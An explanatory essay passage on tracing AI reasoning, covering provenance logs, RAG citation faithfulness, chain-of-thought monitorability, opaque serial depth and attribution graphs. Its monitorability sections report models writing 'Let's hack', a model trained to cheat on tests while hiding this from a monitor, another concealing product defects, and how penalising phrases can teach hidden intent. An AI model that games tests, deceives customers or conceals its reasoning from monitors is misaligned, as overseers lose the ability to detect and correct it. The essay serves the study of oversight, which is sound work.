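Cognitive Emulation is hard to assess because Conjecture has published its principles but no design. Conjecture says it "won't share much in terms of technical details for now" because other developers are racing to build powerful systems. This reason is coherent, since a method for understanding AI systems might also help people build stronger ones. But outsiders have nothing to test, so they can't tell how much Magic each part would contain, or whether a system of understandable parts would still be understandable as a whole.

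The safety argument also has gaps. Conjecture relies on people's long experience of keeping human-level systems safe, but a commenter on the post doubted that people know how to do this, citing corporations as a counterexample. Conjecture also concedes that a malicious or negligent user could defeat the scheme. For instance, the user might give the system far more memory, or speed up the links between its parts, until it was no longer human-level.

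Conjecture also does not claim that the approach is the quickest route to capable AI. It compares the choice to the one between the chess programs Deep Blue, which took a lot of custom work by people, and AlphaZero, which was in some ways simpler and much stronger.

Other systems could adopt the idea of labelling Magic now, even without the missing details. VeriCoT already marks whether a premise came from the source material or from common sense. A designer could just as easily mark every formula that a language model translated, so that readers would know which ones to compare with the original sentences.

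## Recording what the system read and did

Even when an AI system's reasoning can't be broken into explicit steps, it usually starts from documents and ends in actions, and ordinary software can record both. When an AI agent searches a database or sends an email, the model only writes a request. A surrounding program, often called the harness, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The harness can therefore log each document retrieved, tool called, memory read and action taken.

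On one view, this outside record is the trace to rely on, whatever happened inside the model. A model can give a false reason for opening a file, but if it cannot edit the log, the log will still show that it opened the file.

A plain log only lists events in order, though. It might show that an agent opened the photos of the bridge and later refused the truck, but not whether the photos contributed to the refusal. In their June 2026 survey of research on agents, Wang and colleagues propose recording such connections in a graph of each run, which they call its execution provenance.

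### A graph of one run

The graph has two main kinds of node. Evidence units are items whose content someone can compare, such as documents, tool outputs, items in memory, claims and answers. Execution units are events with an actor and a start and end time, such as searches, tool calls and reasoning steps. Nine relations connect the nodes.

| Relation | What it means | How to establish it | In the evidence view? |
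|---|---|---|---|
| Support | An item is a good reason for a claim or action | Read both | Kept |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Read both | Kept |
| Invalidate | Newer evidence of equal or greater authority makes an item unusable | Read both, and check dates and authority | Kept |
| Derive | One item's content is a reworking of another's | Compare them | Kept |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or earlier step | Change it and re-run | Dropped |
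| Trigger | A step would not have happened otherwise | Re-run, or read the log if the harness starts the step automatically | Dropped |
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | Read the log | Dropped |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Read the log | Dropped |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Read the log, or match versions | Dropped |

Several of these relations come from PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013 for describing where data came from. PROV links entities, such as files, to the activities that produced them and the people or programs responsible. It has no way to record that one item is a good reason for another or that two items conflict, so Wang and colleagues added Support and Contradict.

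In the bridge example, the question about the 40-tonne truck *triggers* a search, which *generates* copies of the inspection report, the photo log, the manual and the invoice for the railings. The harness also fetches the old note about another bridge from memory. A calculating step *uses* all of these and *generates* the claim that the limit is 37.4 tonnes. An answering step *uses* that claim and everything else, and *generates* the answer "no".

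The harness can log all of those links. A person or another model then reads the contents and adds the remaining links. The claim about the limit *derives* from the report and the manual, which contain the 44 tonnes and the 15%. The report, photos and manual *support* the claim, and the claim *supports* the "no". Each Support link joins one item to one claim, so the graph doesn't show that the limit depends on all three documents together. The earlier formula showed this by multiplying the letters.

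Suppose the harness supplied the note in both of the runs described earlier, the one that worked from the documents and the one that followed the note. The two graphs are identical so far, because no log contains the link that shows what the answering step *depends on*. In the first run it depends on the 37.4-tonne claim, and in the second it depends on the note. To find this link, someone has to change the note and re-run the system.

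Wang and colleagues also define a projection, a rule that turns the full graph into a smaller one for checking evidence. It keeps the relations about support and content and drops the causal and procedural ones, as the last column of the table shows. It also adds a "candidate" link wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has judged whether the item supports the claim. Here the note and the invoice would each get a candidate link to the "no", so an auditor would know to check them. But the smaller graph is the same for both runs, so the auditor can't tell from it which run followed the note.

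Wang and colleagues used this framework to review 71 works and found three gaps:

- Few systems combine fine-grained records with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions.
- No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.
- Descriptions of logging systems rarely mention signatures or other protection that would reveal later changes, so readers have to trust whoever holds the log.

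The survey covers 71 works, found by starting from 15 well-known ones and following citations in both directions until nothing new met its criteria. A work qualified if it recorded, related, constrained or evaluated the intermediate steps of an agent's run, or laid the foundations for such work. Fifty-one had passed peer review, 17 were preprints and 3 were standards. No independent second reader took part in the screening, and the survey states that its collection isn't exhaustive. The finding about tamper protection deserves the most caution, because the preprints are concentrated in areas that include logging.

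### Citations as traces

The trace that most users see is a citation. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds passages relevant to a question and puts them in the model's context, and the model writes an answer with numbered references to them. In the graph, each reference is a Support link that the model declares. Wang and colleagues rank declared links as the weakest kind, below links that the harness logs or someone checks afterwards.

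A citation can support a claim without recording what the model used to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model may know from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that, and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The paper calls this post-rationalization. The page is a good reason to believe the answer, but editing the page might not change what the model writes.

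To test for this, they gave Command R+, a model trained to produce cited answers, questions answerable from Wikipedia pages. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each one into a different document and asked again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

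The last figure is hard to interpret, because a model may well cite the same document again even if no one has pasted a phrase into it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a control in which they pasted nothing. When they pasted words into relevant but uncited passages, their baseline model's citations followed those words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the plot summary instead.

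Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully overall, and one did slightly worse. The test could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

These experiments show that a few matching words can redirect a citation. Because the passage that originally supported the answer stayed in the context, they don't show where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this more directly in *Cited but Unused*. They took a number, often a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has used the passages, and one that repeats the original has relied on memory.

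Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. The share of claims from memory depends on how far the false number is from the true one. For one model, it was 4.6% when dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved by more than a century. Larger models in the same family tended to rely on memory more, but nobody has run this test on the much larger models that most people use.

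Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at picking out the claims a model made from memory. The edited passages contradicted those claims, and the checkers missed the conflict, which suggests that they were weak. Abbas and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't be the reason here, because the passages disagreed with the claims. But it would make any support checker fail on ordinary documents, where the claim and the passage match however the model reached the claim.

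### Testing influence by removing text

Another approach ignores the model's own citations and measures what happens when parts of the context are missing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sources and compute the probability *p* that the model would give its original response. Repeat this at least 32 times with different selections.
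3. Convert each probability to its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities are confined between 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, which makes them easier to fit with a linear formula.
4. Fit the formula logit ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where each *v* is 1 if that source is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight *w* is the source's score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets many weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 removals were enough to identify the two mainly responsible for the response. In tests on two small models, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, such as removing one sentence at a time. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

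Its scores can still mislead when the answer depends on a combination of sources. Suppose the bridge system has only the report, the photos and the manual, and gives a one-word answer. Each document can be present or missing, which makes eight combinations. The system answers "no" when it has all three documents. It also answers "no" in the four combinations without the report, because it refuses by default when it has no rating. In the other three combinations, it has the report but lacks the photos, the manual or both, so it answers "yes".

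Suppose that "no" has a probability of 0.95 when the system would refuse and 0.05 otherwise. The middle column below gives the weights that fit all eight combinations, before LASSO shrinks them. The last column gives the weights if the system instead states the limit, with a probability of 0.95 when it has all three documents and 0.05 otherwise.

| Source | Score for "no" | Score for "the limit is 37.4 tonnes" |
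|---|---|---|
| Inspection report | −4.4 | +1.5 |
| Photo log | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Manual | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The report gets a negative score for the "no" because, averaged over the combinations, including the report makes a refusal less likely. But the limit that led to the actual refusal was calculated from the report's rating. Scoring the intermediate claim gives all three documents equal credit, so it helps to trace a conclusion one step at a time.

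ContextCite is also slow, since it needs dozens of extra runs for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces a faster method, AT2, which uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads, and some reflect influence better than others. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head by removing text from 2,000 training examples. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run. The scores are about as good as those from methods that need 32 or more runs.

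*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a positive score if it favoured the response and a negative score if it opposed it. The method masks the tokens to be scored, measures how much the log-probability of the response changes, and divides the change among the tokens so that their scores add up to it exactly. In six tests that hid key facts in long texts, DeltaTrace found between 6 and 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace, another method from 2026. But an exact total doesn't guarantee that each token gets the right share. When two changes have a joint effect, DeltaTrace uses the reasonable convention of dividing it equally between them, and doesn't measure how much each contributed.

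Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected ContextCite to reveal when a model had answered from memory, because then no source would get a high score. Abbas and colleagues tried it on one model and found that it couldn't tell claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages. It scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They think removing a passage is the wrong test, because without it the model may give the same answer from memory even if it had used the passage the first time. Replacing a number in the passage forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

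The best alternative tested, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 0.79. But this method mostly detected what the model knew rather than what it used. One model could have produced 220 of its claims without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases.

### Logs that the law requires

Regulators have asked for logs rather than tests of what influenced a system's output. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Other articles require the companies that build and use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

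In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 12 sets detailed logging requirements only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't prescribe a list of events or a format. It doesn't require any log to link a conclusion to its grounds or to record the model's reasoning. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to ask for an explanation of the AI system's role, but a log can comply with Article 12 without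 containing one.

A log is also less useful if nobody can tell exactly which system produced it. An AI system's behaviour depends on its model version, instructions, tools and retrieval settings, and any of these can change while the rest of the software stays the same. In August 2026, Azarang surveyed the public documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI models and agents. He found none that records a digest of this whole configuration by default. A digest is a code computed from the configuration, so it changes whenever the configuration does.

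Sixteen of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents assign version numbers by default, but these are labels and can stop matching what they name. Azarang describes a system whose release label had been wrong for twelve releases in a row while all its digests were correct. His survey covers only what platforms document and record by default, so a careful company could keep better records.

### What a log leaves unexplained

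Even a complete log of inputs and actions doesn't show how the system reasoned from one to the other. In the bridge example, the run that followed the note and the run that worked from the documents would leave the same log, however detailed. Wang and colleagues advise anyone building an auditable agent to log each step rather than each token, and to use the resources this saves to replay runs and have people judge whether the evidence supports the claims. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that testing whether a citation is faithful requires looking inside the model, but the experiments with false numbers suggest that outside tests can settle at least some cases.

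Auditors often don't need to explain the inference. They may want to know whether the system opened the current inspection report, whether it read files it had no permission to read, or who approved an action. If an agent emails confidential data to a stranger, investigators will want to know whether the address came from the user or a web page. Some of the tools that Wang and colleagues review track this by following values from their sources into the arguments of a tool call.

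An auditor can also repeat the model's inference instead of explaining it. Azarang notes that auditing standards treat asking people what they did as weak evidence, to be combined with inspecting records or redoing the work. Asking a model for its reasons provides similarly weak evidence. With the three documents from the log, an auditor can multiply 44 by 0.85 and confirm that a 40-tonne truck is too heavy, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

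But the auditor can't tell from that what the system will do when the 30-tonne truck arrives. To find out whether the note controlled the answer, they would have to remove it and run the system again. They can do this reliably only if the log contains the note's text and identifies the exact configuration that ran.

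## Keeping the written chain of thought as the trace

No log could show whether the bridge system relied on the documents or on the old note. But most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text might show which source the system used. If the chain of thought includes "my notes list this bridge as closed to heavy trucks", an auditor knows to check the note. Some researchers therefore want developers to preserve this written reasoning and make it more informative.

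*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, proposes that an automated monitor read each chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave, so that someone can block or review what it does next. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their chains of thought while doing those things. Their training helps explain why they write this openly. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and if the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing directly teaches the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

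Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful reasoning in the text. On hard tasks, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing intermediate steps. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write them, though Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable.

They also warn that this arrangement is fragile. Much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary English. Developers might train the reasoning to be short or inoffensive, which could make it a less accurate account of how the model decides. Training the answers can also affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both, and new kinds of network might not need written reasoning. Even now, a chain of thought that shows no harmful reasoning is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done that reasoning without writing it down.

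Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions, such as returning to an earlier version of a model if further training has made its reasoning harder to monitor. They don't ask developers to protect monitorability in every case, because training the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model safer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. It looked for outside access to the reasoning and the network's design, and for measures of readability, faithfulness, how much harm the monitor misses and how much the text helps the monitor. Each item had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported them all.

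### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, so information moves up the stack and forward through the text. Information can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it in again. So if a calculation needs more sequential steps than one trip up the stack allows, the model must write some intermediate result into the text.

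The limit applies only to steps that have to happen one after another. A network can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 512 results in pairs, and so on. It can't shorten a calculation this way if each step needs the result of the one before.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this limit into a number. They treat the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points that a person can read, such as the written tokens. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable point. Since different circuits can compute the same function *f*, they define depth using the shallowest one:

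depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*))

The circuits must be of reasonable size, which excludes a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure one they can construct, which gives an upper bound on the true depth.

The smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights in parallel (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output needs 3 more steps to multiply and add, so the total depth is 9.

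For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, the bound is 11,662 steps, and doubling the length adds only 20 more. Other designs would allow much longer stretches of unwritten reasoning.

| Design | What carries reasoning forward | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | Grows with the number of layers, and only slightly with text length |
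| Recurrent network | Written tokens and an internal state passed from token to token | Grows with layers plus tokens |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | The network's final activations, fed back in place of a token | Grows with layers times tokens of reasoning |
| Lasting memory made of activations | Unreadable contents that the model can rework between queries | No fixed limit |

For example, if Gemma 3 27B fed its activations back for 1,000 steps instead of writing 1,000 tokens, the bound would rise from under 12,000 to more than 11 million.

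These figures depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's bound is 1.1 times that of the matching ordinary model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for such cases. Roughly, text counts as readable if the model first learned to write it by imitating material that people can understand, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat its text as another kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training begins. But the text still counts as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning makes it illegible in practice. The resulting number therefore measures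 how much unwritten reasoning a design allows, but not whether anyone can follow the written part.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument from necessity doesn't cover short reasoning. The bridge calculation is one multiplication and one comparison, which a capable model can probably do without writing anything down. Following the old note takes even less computation. So the limit on serial steps gives no reason to think the written calculation produced the refusal. Korbak and colleagues concede that some serious harms may not need much reasoning.

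Opaque serial depth also measures only the length of the longest path, not how much reasoning happens in parallel. A network could process hundreds of considerations at once without writing any of them down.

Even when information must pass through the text, readers may not understand it, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think that models mostly use words as people do because they first learned language from human writing. That is a reasonable expectation about what training produces, but the network's design doesn't guarantee it.

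Some networks run the same layers several times before producing each token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*... (Kahn, September 2026) covered reports that OpenAI had used such loops in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. A fixed number of loops multiplies a network's depth by at most that number, whereas feeding activations back at every token multiplies it by the length of the reasoning.

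Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested how looping affects monitorability in small open models that let the user choose the number of loops. They gave the models hints and told them to conceal that they were using the hints. When one model went from four loops to eight, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 78% to 42%. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on five other tasks. But looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

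### Measuring what a monitor can learn

Researchers at OpenAI built a set of 13 evaluations for a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each one, a monitor, which is itself a language model, reads what another model wrote and tries to work out something about its behaviour. There are three kinds:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change the input and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For the bridge, they could run the system with and without the old note.
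- **Process.** Experts choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as one that requires particular theorems, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor predicts something about the output that researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats on the tests it is supposed to pass.

The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should flag and clears 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

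Intervention tests need an adjustment because the model might have given the same answer anyway. Suppose the bridge system refuses the truck in 40% of runs without the note and in every run with it. The note then accounts for at least 60% of the refusals in runs that include it. A monitor that flags 60% of those refusals therefore gets full credit, and one that flags 45% gets three-quarters of the credit. The credit depends on how many refusals the monitor flags, not on whether the note caused those particular refusals.

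Random variation can also distort the score. When a change has no real effect, it still appears to have one in about half of small samples. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, now use 60% of the runs to decide which cases to include and the rest to score them. The old method had shown monitorability falling late in one training run, but the new method left too few valid cases at that stage to report a score.

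OpenAI found that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly monitorable, and that reading the chain of thought usually worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Further training did little harm to monitorability in two large reinforcement learning runs. There were exceptions to these findings. Monitorability was very low, for example, on a test of whether models adjust their ethical judgements to please the user. These results are from 2025, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor.

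The tests also suggest that developers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using a smaller model and having it reason for longer. Such a model can perform about as well as a large one that reasons briefly, and more of its work appears in the text. The developer must either use more computing power or accept slightly worse performance for the same computing power, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the *monitorability tax*. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

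Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the model afterwards whether it used a hint or did anything suspicious. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was brief. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought behind it, so the new chains of thought revealed more than the replies to the user.

### Training models to write better traces

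Rewarding chains of thought that look honest and clear could teach a model to produce that appearance while something else determines its answer. For instance, if a monitor penalises the phrase "Let's hack", a model can leave out the phrase and hack anyway. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI's policy is to avoid strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't fully stop training from affecting it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding safe-looking answers can make the reasoning look safe too. The model may generalise from its answers to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

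*ReFIne*, a method by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), rewards the form of the trace. The model restates the problem, lists the facts it will use and makes a plan before it reasons. After answering, it assesses its own work and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10. Sun and colleagues first trained three small models on about 8,000 examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 more problems. The reward had four equally weighted parts, for getting the right answer, having every section in order, referring back to earlier sections and giving accurate confidence scores. A model that gives a confidence of 8 gets 0.96 of the confidence reward if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong.

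The trained models almost always followed the format, and another language model usually judged their reasoning easier to read than that of models trained only for correct answers. Sun and colleagues also added a line to some problems saying that a professor had given the answer, and looked at cases where this hint turned a wrong answer into a right one. On competition mathematics, the middle-sized *ReFIne* model acknowledged the hint 96% of the time, compared with 49% for its counterpart. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model led by only 86% to 82%, which is within the variation between runs.

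The reward for referring back is easy to satisfy, since it checks only whether the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appear in the reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that corrupting the sections sharply reduced accuracy, which is evidence that the sections matter. But a model that mentioned its list of facts and then ignored it would receive the same reward.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid judging the text's appearance. They reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the answer beyond what the question already does, a quantity called conditional mutual information. The model writes several chains and answers for the same question. For each answer, the method compares its probability after its own chain with its average probability after all the chains:

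reward = [ln *p*(answer | question, own chain) − ln(average *p*(answer | question, each chain))] ÷ answer length

Suppose the bridge system writes two chains. One works out the 37.4-tonne limit and makes a one-token "no" 90% likely. The other leaves out the corrosion and makes "no" only 10% likely. The average is 50%, so the first chain's reward for "no" is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If both chains had been vague and left "no" at 50%, the reward would have been ln(1) = 0. Anwar and colleagues cap the reward so that the top quarter of chains all count equally, which concentrates training on the less informative chains.

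The model could still invent a code, such as opening the chain with "Certainly" whenever it will answer "no". To discourage this, the method penalises the model for answering differently from its original version when both are given the same chain. The original model wouldn't answer "no" because a chain opened with "Certainly", so the trained model is penalised if it does. The method also uses no monitor during training, so the model can't learn to evade a particular one.

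In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a small model trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor.

| Model | Runs that cheated | Programs that really worked | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded only for longer chains | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward, no penalty for codes | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
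| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method made cheating rarer and easier to detect. The chains in the second row were about as long as those in the last, so length doesn't explain the improvement. Copying the answer into the reasoning doesn't explain it either, because removing the copies hardly changed the results. The model wrote more working programs mostly because it switched to chains that already led it to correct code. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

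In another experiment, a larger model had learned to hide product defects from customers. Training cut its denials from 56% to 25% of cases with defects, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining deception, up from 39%. Tests that cut the reasoning short showed that the reasoning influenced the output more after training in both experiments. The tests showed no such increase on three sets of harmful requests, although monitors predicted the model's behaviour better there too. Anwar and colleagues have not yet established whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

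Information in the text is also useful only if the monitor can extract it. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar and colleagues showed that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

### Why a monitor needs less than a trace

Guan and colleagues value monitorability over faithfulness partly because it requires less. A model doing long multiplication may leave out 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows that fact can still follow the work. Catching misbehaviour often takes only one revealing sentence. In the bridge example, "my notes list it as closed" would be enough to alert a monitor, whereas a full trace would have to identify the note and every other ground that mattered, and show how each led to the answer.

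The mutual-information reward doesn't require the chain to cite sources. A chain that reads "this truck is too heavy, so the answer is no" makes the answer as predictable as one that cites the report, the photos and the manual, so it could earn the same reward. And if the note makes the system answer with a bare "no" every time, the question and note already determine the answer, so no chain can add information about it and the model earns nothing for mentioning the note. *ReFIne* comes closer to a full trace by making the model list its facts, but the model still selects which facts to list.

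Intervention tests also miss some steps that a trace needs. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that they leave out cases where a change affected the reasoning but not the outcome. For example, a slightly higher rating for the bridge changes the limit but not the refusal. That change doesn't matter to a monitor trying to explain the refusal, but an auditor checking the limit needs to know which rating the system used.

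## Recovering the reasoning from the model's internals

If the bridge system refuses the truck because of the old note but writes only about tonnages, its chain of thought won't reveal the note's role. But the note must have changed some of the numbers the network computed to reach its refusal. Some researchers therefore regard the computation as the real trace and try to recover it from the trained network.

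Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can measure every number in a network exactly, change any part of it and repeat any experiment perfectly. But the meaningful parts of the computation usually don't correspond to single numbers, so researchers have to find those parts and the connections between them.

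### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps how a model got from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token. The neurons in the MLP layers are the obvious units to study, but a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

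Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to do the work of the MLP layers using more readable units, called features. The training minimises

error in reproducing the MLP outputs + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One that is active on passages about rusty metal might get the label "corrosion".

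The replacement doesn't match the original perfectly. In a test on a smaller model, on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, the replacement chose the same next token only half the time. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference between the two networks. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where information moves, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

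The next step is to calculate how much each active feature affected each later one:

effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

With attention fixed, the effects on a feature add up. Suppose a "too heavy" feature in the bridge system receives +4 from a feature for the truck's weight, +3 from a "corrosion" feature, −2 from a feature for the 44-tonne rating and +1 from an error term. Its total input is 6.

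Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the method prunes the graph. It makes all the effects positive and scales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table of direct effects, the influence of each node on every other is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

where *A*² covers paths of two steps, *A*³ covers paths of three, and so on. The method keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

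The finished graph describes the replacement network, so it gives only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change features inside the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento".

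This test is like swapping the girder photos, but it changes an intermediate step that the model never wrote down. A tester who can change only the prompt cannot directly alter that step.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the cases that worked, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

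One reason for the failures is that the method takes attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year World War II ended from a list of three. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap when tracing an answer to its sources, because attention brings information from the documents to the answer. The graph might show the bridge's rating arriving from the inspection report without showing why the model attended to the report instead of the note. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns.

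Error terms cause other failures. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, Haiku refused, but nearly everything in the graph at those letters was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. Unlike the fixed attention patterns, an error term at least marks where the explanation stops, much as Conjecture wants engineers to label their Magic.

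The graphs also show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. For instance, Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the question is about someone familiar. To explain why the model answered, a researcher has to guess that these inactive features matter and add them to the graph.

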